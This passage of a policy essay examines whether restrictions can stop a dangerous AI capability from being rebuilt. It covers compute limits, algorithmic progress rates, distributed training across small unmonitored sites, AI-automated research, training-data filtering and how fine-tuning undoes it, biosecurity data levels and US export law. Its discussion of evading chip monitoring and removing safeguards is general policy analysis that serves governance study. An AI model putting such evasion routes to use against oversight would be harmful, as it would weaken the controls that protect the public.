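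A wave of serious flaws followed, which some people called Black October. Two were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and others were in GitLab, where programmers store code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but wrote that he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and turbulent change he expected in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

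Real attacks recorded up to early December don't strongly support either side. Of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. He infers that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers, but the low number could also mean that defenders fixed them in time. Security researchers found the PHP flaws by auditing the code with closed models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Public evidence doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 played a part in any of the October incidents, including the one at Binance.

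It might have played a part without anyone knowing, since no company sees what criminals ask a model they run on their own machines. Three months is also a short time for investigators to work out how an attack happened.

Lambert's argument has another weakness. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 arrived, but most of them would not have used it before an open release in April. A quiet September might therefore mean that the head start worked. The low number of fixes counts against this explanation. If defenders had fixed only a few per cent of the flaws they knew about, the software that GLM-5.3 could attack in September had changed little since April.

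How convincing that is depends on which flaws they fixed. Browsers, operating systems and cloud services account for much of the danger, and the companies that make them were among the first to get Mythos Preview. A few thousand patches in those products could matter more than tens of thousands of unfixed flaws in obscure programs. Nobody has published figures that would settle this, such as the share of the most dangerous flaws that users were protected from by the end of August.

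### What the delay was worth

Two decisions by Anthropic helped protect the public in April, in different ways. Keeping the weights private meant that nobody could download the model and remove its safeguards. This probably accounts for most of the delay, and Anthropic could have kept them private while selling access to everyone. Limiting access to selected organisations helped because, by Anthropic's own account, no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. This restriction mattered most until Anthropic had better safeguards.

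How much a longer delay would have helped depends on how fast people could fix flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model finds 200 serious flaws in one project and its volunteers can fix 10 a month. A five-month delay lets them fix 50, even if a better model finds 400. Doubling the number of people who can write and check patches would raise that to 100, as would doubling the delay. Anthropic came to a similar view. When it widened Glasswing in June, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

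This only partly supports Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. Defenders learned of the danger early, got the capability first and used it on a very large scale, but they didn't finish adapting before the buffer ended. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models and could give defenders another lead.

Hacking is also an unusually favourable case for this strategy, because the model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch. Defences against the pandemic viruses that worry Amodei take longer to build. In five months governments could perhaps tighten the screening of DNA orders and buy masks, but they would have little chance of protecting a whole population against a new virus.

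## How much computing power redevelopment needs

Z.ai could build GLM-5.3 because it had a public model, GLM-5.2, to start from and enough chips to train it further. Nobody can take GLM-5.2 back, but governments can still restrict chips, and supporters of chip control hope this will stop people from turning public software into D. Whether they are right depends on what the chips are needed for. Someone redeveloping D may need computing power to find a new method, prove that it works in large models, train D, and run it.

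Training takes by far the most computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Finding a method can take as little hardware as running a model, and proving that the method works takes more than that but less than training. Since large data centres are much easier to find than small ones, inspectors would have a good chance of catching a secret training run but hardly any chance of noticing a small laboratory or a single running copy of D.

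### Finding an idea

The best evidence on small laboratories comes from the history of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers described their training in detail. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that these models and their predecessors used. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the estimates. Barnett also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware.

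The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. This is somewhat more than its larger model alone needed, because the researchers also trained many variants. Their machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100, a modern chip that could repeat all their experiments within a day.

About half of the innovations took less hardware than eight H100s, and about half took less total compute than training GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP. The draft treaty would leave sets of 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a set can perform 10²¹ FLOP in under a day. A limit on chips alone would therefore have left researchers free to find many of the ideas behind modern models, which is one reason the treaty also restricts research. Barnett similarly concludes that, despite American export controls, rival countries probably already have enough chips to keep improving their algorithms.

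Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's training across many chips, on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips could therefore have stopped ZeRO, even though a limit on total calculations would not have.

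These figures cover successful experiments in published papers. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests of whether an idea still helps in large models, and anything closed companies have not published. But the researchers had little reason to limit their use of computing power, so a group short of chips could probably have managed with less.

Total compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. A laboratory of that size would be much easier to find. But the trend may partly reflect researchers using whatever chips they have, so it doesn't show that new ideas will require that many.

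### Proving that it works at scale

An idea is less useful if nobody can tell whether it is good. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Other ideas look modest in small models but prove extremely valuable in large ones.

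In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured innovations by the compute they save. If an old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only *C* / *f*, the gain is *f*. For most of the innovations they tested, *f* was below 2 and seemed to stay about the same at every scale.

The transformer was different. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers alongside small LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend holds at larger scales, the transformer reduced the compute needed about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, when a typical notable model took around 10²² FLOP.

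Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more training data, also helped more at scale, and was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. The other innovations in the calculation came to 2.6. Multiplying these together gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

so a developer with a 2023 budget needed roughly 3,400 times less compute than one who had stuck with LSTMs. At the smallest scale in the experiments, the total gain was less than 100, even with an allowance for better data.

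The large figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a seventh as many as the larger model of 2017, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating such results over five orders of magnitude. But a separate study found a similar pattern. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes tests on a scaled-down GPT-2, in which three improvements that work at any size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5. It estimates that the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models.

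Barnett's result and Gundlach's are compatible, as the transformer shows. Eight old graphics chips were enough to invent it, and it already beat its rivals at that size, but most of the gain went to companies that later built large clusters. A secret laboratory might discover an advance like the transformer without anyone noticing, but to get the full benefit it would have to train a model big enough for inspectors to find.

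A laboratory limited to eight chips might also accumulate many promising ideas and have trouble telling which ones mattered. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Its inventors tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that weren't short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew. With a few hundred hidden chips, the laboratory could do much better, because experiments of that size probably let skilled researchers predict the results of larger ones. A government could afford that many chips, and inspectors might not find them.

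Outsiders can skip much of this stage once someone has shown that an idea works, as OpenAI did with o1. Restrictions on large experiments therefore protect D best before anyone has built it.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws two lessons for policy. If the most valuable ideas help only at large scale, a firm limit on the size of training runs will hold for longer than people had assumed, and governments have less need to ban research. But if governments let training runs grow and try to suppress the ideas instead, they will probably fail, because such ideas get harder to keep secret as everyone's clusters grow. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM on a 2026 computing budget, so researchers would need much less skill to notice its value now than in 2017.

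Both lessons depend on the future resembling the past. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress comes from the trial-and-error training that follows. Forethought thinks this later training probably also works better in large models, but nobody has measured the effect well.

### How fast the requirement falls

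Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

The lower figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured its slope. The average of these slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, was 60× per year, and the median was 16×. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

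Slopes like these can depend on very few models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace were extrapolated from these two models, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹² ≈ 244 million in a year. Developers also train for the tests, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

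Better data explains some of the rest. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and many models learn from the answers of stronger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of this method, called distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the smaller model, but only after someone has trained the larger one.

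Allowing for all this, Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, also gives a higher rate than the original threefold estimate.

Suppose now that D needs *G* times more training compute than the law allows, and that algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by a factor *r* every year. D will fit under the limit after

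*t* = ln *G* / ln *r*

years. If D takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the law prohibits runs above 10²⁴, as the draft treaty would, *G* is 100.

| Source of the rate | Yearly reduction | Time to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 7.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3× | 4.2 years |
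| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 years |

A government that expected to have four years might have only one. But the highest rates of progress probably wouldn't apply under a legal limit, because the limit would slow progress. Forethought, for example, used somewhat different projections from the same research to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute budgets grew, but would have doubled every 13 months if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed budget came from the switch to transformers, and nobody knows whether another such switch is coming.

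The highest rates also include many gains from distillation, which requires a stronger model to learn from. The gap may therefore close within a year or two if a company sells access to D. If the company keeps D to itself, or nobody has built it, four years or more seems a better guess than one year, but the estimates are too uncertain for a government to count on having that long.

### What cheaper training does for the leaders

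In the calculation above, cheaper training helps only followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. As better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training, more groups can afford any given capability. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

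But a company that already has a large budget can use the same savings to train a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Suppose a leader can use 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower 10²⁵, and the compute required for any given capability falls tenfold a year. After two years, the follower can build what the leader could build at the start. By then, the leader can do with 10²⁷ FLOP what would originally have taken 10²⁹, so it is still a hundredfold ahead.

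Dangerous capabilities will therefore usually appear first in the models of the few companies that spend the most, and a government that watches those companies will get some warning. The gap between them and other developers may even widen, because they have been raising their budgets faster and keep some of their improvements secret. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods that work best at large scale help large developers more than small ones.

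A leader's advantage doesn't make D harmless once followers have it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, as Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview, but warn that biotechnology may favour attackers too strongly for this to help much. The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a richer developer can hardly improve on that. If a certain level of skill is enough to design a dangerous virus, a follower's model that reaches that level is dangerous even if the leader has a better one.

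### Spreading a training run over many sites

Chip limits work best if a large training run has to happen in one large data centre. Distributed training can avoid that requirement by splitting the work among many smaller sites, which exchange results over ordinary long-distance connections.

A thousand sets of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty, could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in

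10²⁶ / (1,000 × 1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 73 days

if the slow connections cost no time. The chips would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, and whoever ran the project would have to hide a thousand sites and their staff. A state might manage that, but a criminal group almost certainly couldn't.

After two years of tenfold algorithmic progress, training the same model would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten sets costing about $5 million could do it in the same 73 days. Distributed training and algorithmic progress together are therefore a much greater threat to a chip limit than either is alone.

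Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so each could handle only a small model. They could also reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring, though this would intrude more on privacy. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns that a distributed run produces, although a skilled group might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could look for the organisers. These measures seem to have some chance against a project with hundreds of sites, but a project with ten would be difficult to find. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for distributed training, and a later ban couldn't withdraw what they have published.

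### A method that needs hardly any chips

All these estimates assume that D will be a large language model or something like it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most dangerous AI to be something else. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that somebody will discover a learning method closer to the human brain's, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip would then be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could do that. Knowing where the large data centres are would help only slightly in preventing this.

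Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The human genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for science or engineering, yet it builds a brain that can learn both. He infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm must exist. This is a good reason to think that present methods can be improved, but a much weaker reason to believe the figure of one gaming chip, which depends on his opinions about what the brain computes. He points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about that.

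One objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. Others expect language models to become superintelligent before anyone finds an alternative, but he thinks language models will never become superintelligent.

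The history of language models is some evidence against his view, since their biggest gains came from methods that work better with more computing power. He would answer that results from one kind of AI don't carry over to another. His description of language models as another helpful research tool looks less convincing now that they appear to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. But they could also help someone find the method he is worried about.

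If Byrnes is right, chip limits would fail almost completely, and so would the plan to prepare during a buffer period. He thinks the new kind of AI might need no more than 30 person-years to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence, so nobody would get much warning. Only controlling the research could help, and he considers that hopeless because the researchers experiment with toy models and post their results online. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help these researchers, who can present their work as the safer alternative.

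A government can't base much policy on a possibility this uncertain. It is a reason not to rely on chip control alone, but it doesn't make chip control useless against the systems that companies are building now.

### When AI does the research

A small secret laboratory can get eight chips more easily than it can get a team of skilled researchers. AI that can do research would remove the shortage of researchers. A group could give a model the published papers, tell it that D is possible, and leave it to run experiments day and night.

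The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Most of that came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

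Anthropic's staff guessed that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and an individual's productivity differs from the company's. METR researcher Kwa (2026) made a more careful estimate from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

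None of this shows that AI can replace computing power. Anthropic's researchers have huge numbers of chips, and METR found only that training compute did not grow faster than before, so it may still have grown. An automated researcher still has to test ideas, and those that pay off only at scale need large experiments. METR saw no strong evidence that a shortage of chips or data would stop further acceleration within a year, but it acknowledges in its report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that its view of such bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could also hold back automated researchers, even millions of them.

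Redevelopment depends most on whether a model can repeat what people have already achieved. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested this with the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each record builds on the one before. The researchers gave an AI agent one record and asked it to produce the improvement that led to the next.

Agents using DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini struggled to match the human speed-ups, even with detailed explanations of the exact code changes. Their difficulty in working from a written description resembles the problem of tacit knowledge in bomb programmes. But both models date from early 2025, and current ones are far better at programming, so the result is a poor guide to what an outsider's AI could reproduce today.

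Running an automated researcher also takes chips. A laboratory with 16 H100s would have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one copy of one of the largest open-weight models, with little room left for experiments. This obstacle is unlikely to last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

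Once open-weight models can do research well, small groups everywhere will be able to use them as research staff. In the earlier waiting-time model, doubling every group's yearly chance of success halves the wait for D. AI would also let groups with no researchers join the search.

Scher argues that government inspectors could watch automated researchers more strictly than human ones, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections. They could do this on the servers of a regulated company, but not on a private machine they don't know about.

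## Whether withheld training data can block a capability

An automated researcher can read every published paper and test new training methods on a few chips. But it can't work out by reasoning alone how a mutation changes a virus, because living cells are too complicated. Somebody has to measure the effect in a laboratory. If D is a model that helps design viruses and needs thousands of these measurements, a clever outsider with plenty of chips may still be unable to build it.

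The main difference between data and ideas is that data can require laboratory work to reproduce. That work is slow and expensive, and with dangerous pathogens it usually requires special facilities and official permission. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlling data may therefore be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological AI, now that computing power and programming skill are so widely available. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a report by the US National Academies, says that good biological datasets are also scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

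Withholding training data can block a dangerous capability only if a model can't acquire that capability without the data. Researchers have tested this through data filtering, removing material on a dangerous subject before training a model.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a second program to keep harmless documents in the final stage, and deleted about 5% of that stage's documents.

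The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

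Safeguards that developers add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the further training that anyone can give a downloaded model. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

That is a big improvement, but it isn't much protection in absolute terms. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text may be harder. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 making the collection that O'Brien's team used, together with its test questions. O'Brien's team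 guesses that good material for fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter some individuals but would hardly deter a state.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. This is true of a single fact, but less true of a task that involves understanding and combining many documents. A capable model with a search tool could help with such a task even if its training had left out the whole subject.

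The models were also small, and the test covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out a project. A much stronger model might infer some of what the filter had removed. The limited evidence on size is encouraging, however. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, though its largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

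### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of text, using 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers published the weights, the code and the training materials, but left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. At first this seemed to work well. When people asked Evo 2 for the genomes of such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

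The excluded genomes were still in public databases, though, and later studies used them to restore part of the missing ability. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one study in which further training on viruses that infect humans made Evo 2 better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the model could recover excluded knowledge quickly in some cases. What it learned about some viruses carried over to closely related species, but much less to more distant groups. A filter that removed only the few most dangerous species would therefore achieve little while data on their relatives remained available.

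Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 held some information relevant to viruses before any further training, presumably because it had learned general rules of biology from other organisms. If models can learn enough that way, withholding data on viruses won't block D.

Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these studies couldn't establish how much the filter had weakened the model. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched versions of their own protein models, with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect proteins, but the increase in size did not make up for the missing data. For viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from it as the unfiltered ones (95% interval 13% to 60%), while for other proteins they gained 99% as much.

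Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

They nevertheless consider their results encouraging for controlling data, because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well. This is compatible with what Wei and colleagues found, since species within a family are much more alike than species from different families. The results are still only indirect evidence about weapons, because the tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and this type of model is relatively poor at viruses even without a filter. An attacker would also have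 to obtain materials and then build, test and release the virus, as Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). That reason is weak when anyone can download the missing data and add them back to the model for $80. It would be much stronger if the data were unavailable, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controlling data could therefore make it easier to publish models.

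### Limiting access to new data

After a conference in 2025 to mark fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | New data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
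| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who downloads what |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure facility |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the known natural ones | Users screened in advance, in a secure facility |

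The secure facilities would be computer systems like those medical researchers already use, where scientists send their programs to the data and only checked results may leave. For the most hazardous data, operators would also have to stop users from taking the weights of any model they trained, since the model would contain much of what made the data dangerous. Training a large model inside such a system would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for one that small laboratories could use.

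An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, likewise wants to manage access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

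NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would control access to the models instead of the training data, with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. This could work for models on a developer's own servers, but it comes too late for Evo 2, whose weights are already public.

The whole approach depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption, which might be wrong, that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that their levels would need revision if models could learn enough from such data. A great many sequences are public. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* says restrictions "could buy meaningful time", but also says that nobody is doing the experiments that would confirm this.

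### Objections from open science

Open data speed up research and let other scientists check it, so any restriction has drawbacks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a writer at the University of Virginia, gives a troubling example. In January 2020 scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers started work within days. If they had waited a month for a committee to approve access, many more people could have died.

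Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers the objection for the outbreak virus, but vaccine developers also relied on years of earlier research on related viruses. Under the proposal, some of that research might have been available only to approved users, and a laboratory that had never needed approval would have had to apply during the emergency. The exemption also weakens the controls, because data released during an outbreak remain public afterwards.

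Approval can be slow and arbitrary even in normal times. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which control access to human genetic data, can take months to consider a request, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) adds that controls should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). That will be difficult if access depends on credentials that rich universities can provide more easily. But scientists already accept similar limits to protect patients' privacy, and Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's authors, wants legitimate researchers to keep their access. She objects to putting sensitive data online "where no one can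 track who downloads it".

*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A government could use the same filters to remove historical events or political opinions from a model. This is a good reason to be careful about who chooses what to filter, but it is a weaker objection to restricting a narrow class of virus measurements, which would leave nearly all biological data open.

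### Why this works poorly for hacking

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software, and that its skill at hacking was a by-product of its general ability. The model also found flaws that nobody had found before, so its training data could not have described them. Deleting every text about hacking might make such a model less familiar with attackers' tools, but it would still understand programs well enough to notice mistakes in them. If a developer deleted enough programming material to prevent that, few customers would want the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives coding as an example of an ability that is valuable and open to misuse.

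Even a narrower filter has trouble separating harmful from harmless text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous passages in the training data instead of deleting them. For biology, the researchers could preserve the model's other knowledge with ordinary encyclopedia text, but for hacking they had to add thousands of computer security documents. Harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse legitimate questions.

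Much of the relevant text is already public, including databases of known flaws that defenders need. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that researchers rarely release records of complex attacks on real systems. But a model can practise on copies of public software, where it takes seconds to check whether an attack worked. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments of this kind. An outsider therefore needs only chips to produce new training data for hacking, whereas producing data on viruses requires a laboratory.

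Withholding data would be even less effective against a D that is dangerous because it is generally more capable than people. Such a system would learn to reason and plan from almost everything in its training data, so no small part would be worth withholding.

### When data are sequesterable

Training data can pass the four-part test for a sequesterable precursor if they are new, costly to produce and held by few people. A large set of measurements of how mutations change dangerous viruses could meet all three conditions if its makers restrict access before first publishing or sharing it. The virus genomes that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data were expensive to collect, but they fail the test because they are public.

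Whether data are worth withholding depends on what it would cost to get equally useful data by any route. If a model can learn the same thing from public sequences, or if automated laboratories make the measurements cheap, the original data are no longer worth guarding. An AI company's private practice environments may be new and expensive, but it is doubtful that withholding them would block a capability, because a rival can build its own or distill a model that has already trained in them.

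The number of holders matters because any one of them can make the data public. Few laboratories can do large-scale work on dangerous viruses, and governments license or fund many of them, which makes them easier to find than people with a few chips. But these laboratories are in several countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the controls will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

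## What the law can restrict after publication

The controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would cover only new virus data. American law on software has much the same limit. The government has strong powers over information before its holder publishes it, but weak ones afterwards. Officials could reverse the policy choices that cause part of this weakness. The rest would remain because the Constitution protects publication and people in other countries also have copies.

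### The exclusion for published software

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for exporting items with both civilian and military uses. Its rules have long covered software and technical data as well as goods (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). However, they exclude most software and technology that are "published", meaning that the public can get them and is free to pass them on. To publish something in this sense, it is enough to post a file on an open website, present a method at a conference that anyone can attend, or submit a paper to a journal that will make it public.

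The transformer paper and its code need no export licence because they are published, and neither do open weights that users may freely copy. An unpublished training method doesn't get this exemption. But most exports of a technology need a licence only if the US Commerce Department has put it on its control list, and few AI methods are on the list.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to US export controls. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control did not apply to published weights. For many countries, an American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to even one customer, but it could have posted them publicly without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, criticizes this exemption for leaving most open-source AI development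 outside the controls. The Trump administration has since chosen not to enforce the rule.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights once they are public. That is a good reason not to try to restrict copies of a model that is already released, but a weaker reason to let a company publish its next model, which has no public copies yet.

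### Files for printing guns

The exclusion is only a regulation, and Commerce has already narrowed it once for files that were on the internet. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department, which then controlled firearms exports, told the group to take the files down. Wilson complied, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times and put copies on file-sharing sites.

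The group sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court left the restriction in place without ruling on that argument. The Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish the files, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the agreement.

The government then moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to Commerce's, under which files on a public website would have counted as published. Commerce closed this gap in 2020 with an exception that requires a licence to post a file for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, if the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The exception took effect in 2021, after more litigation.

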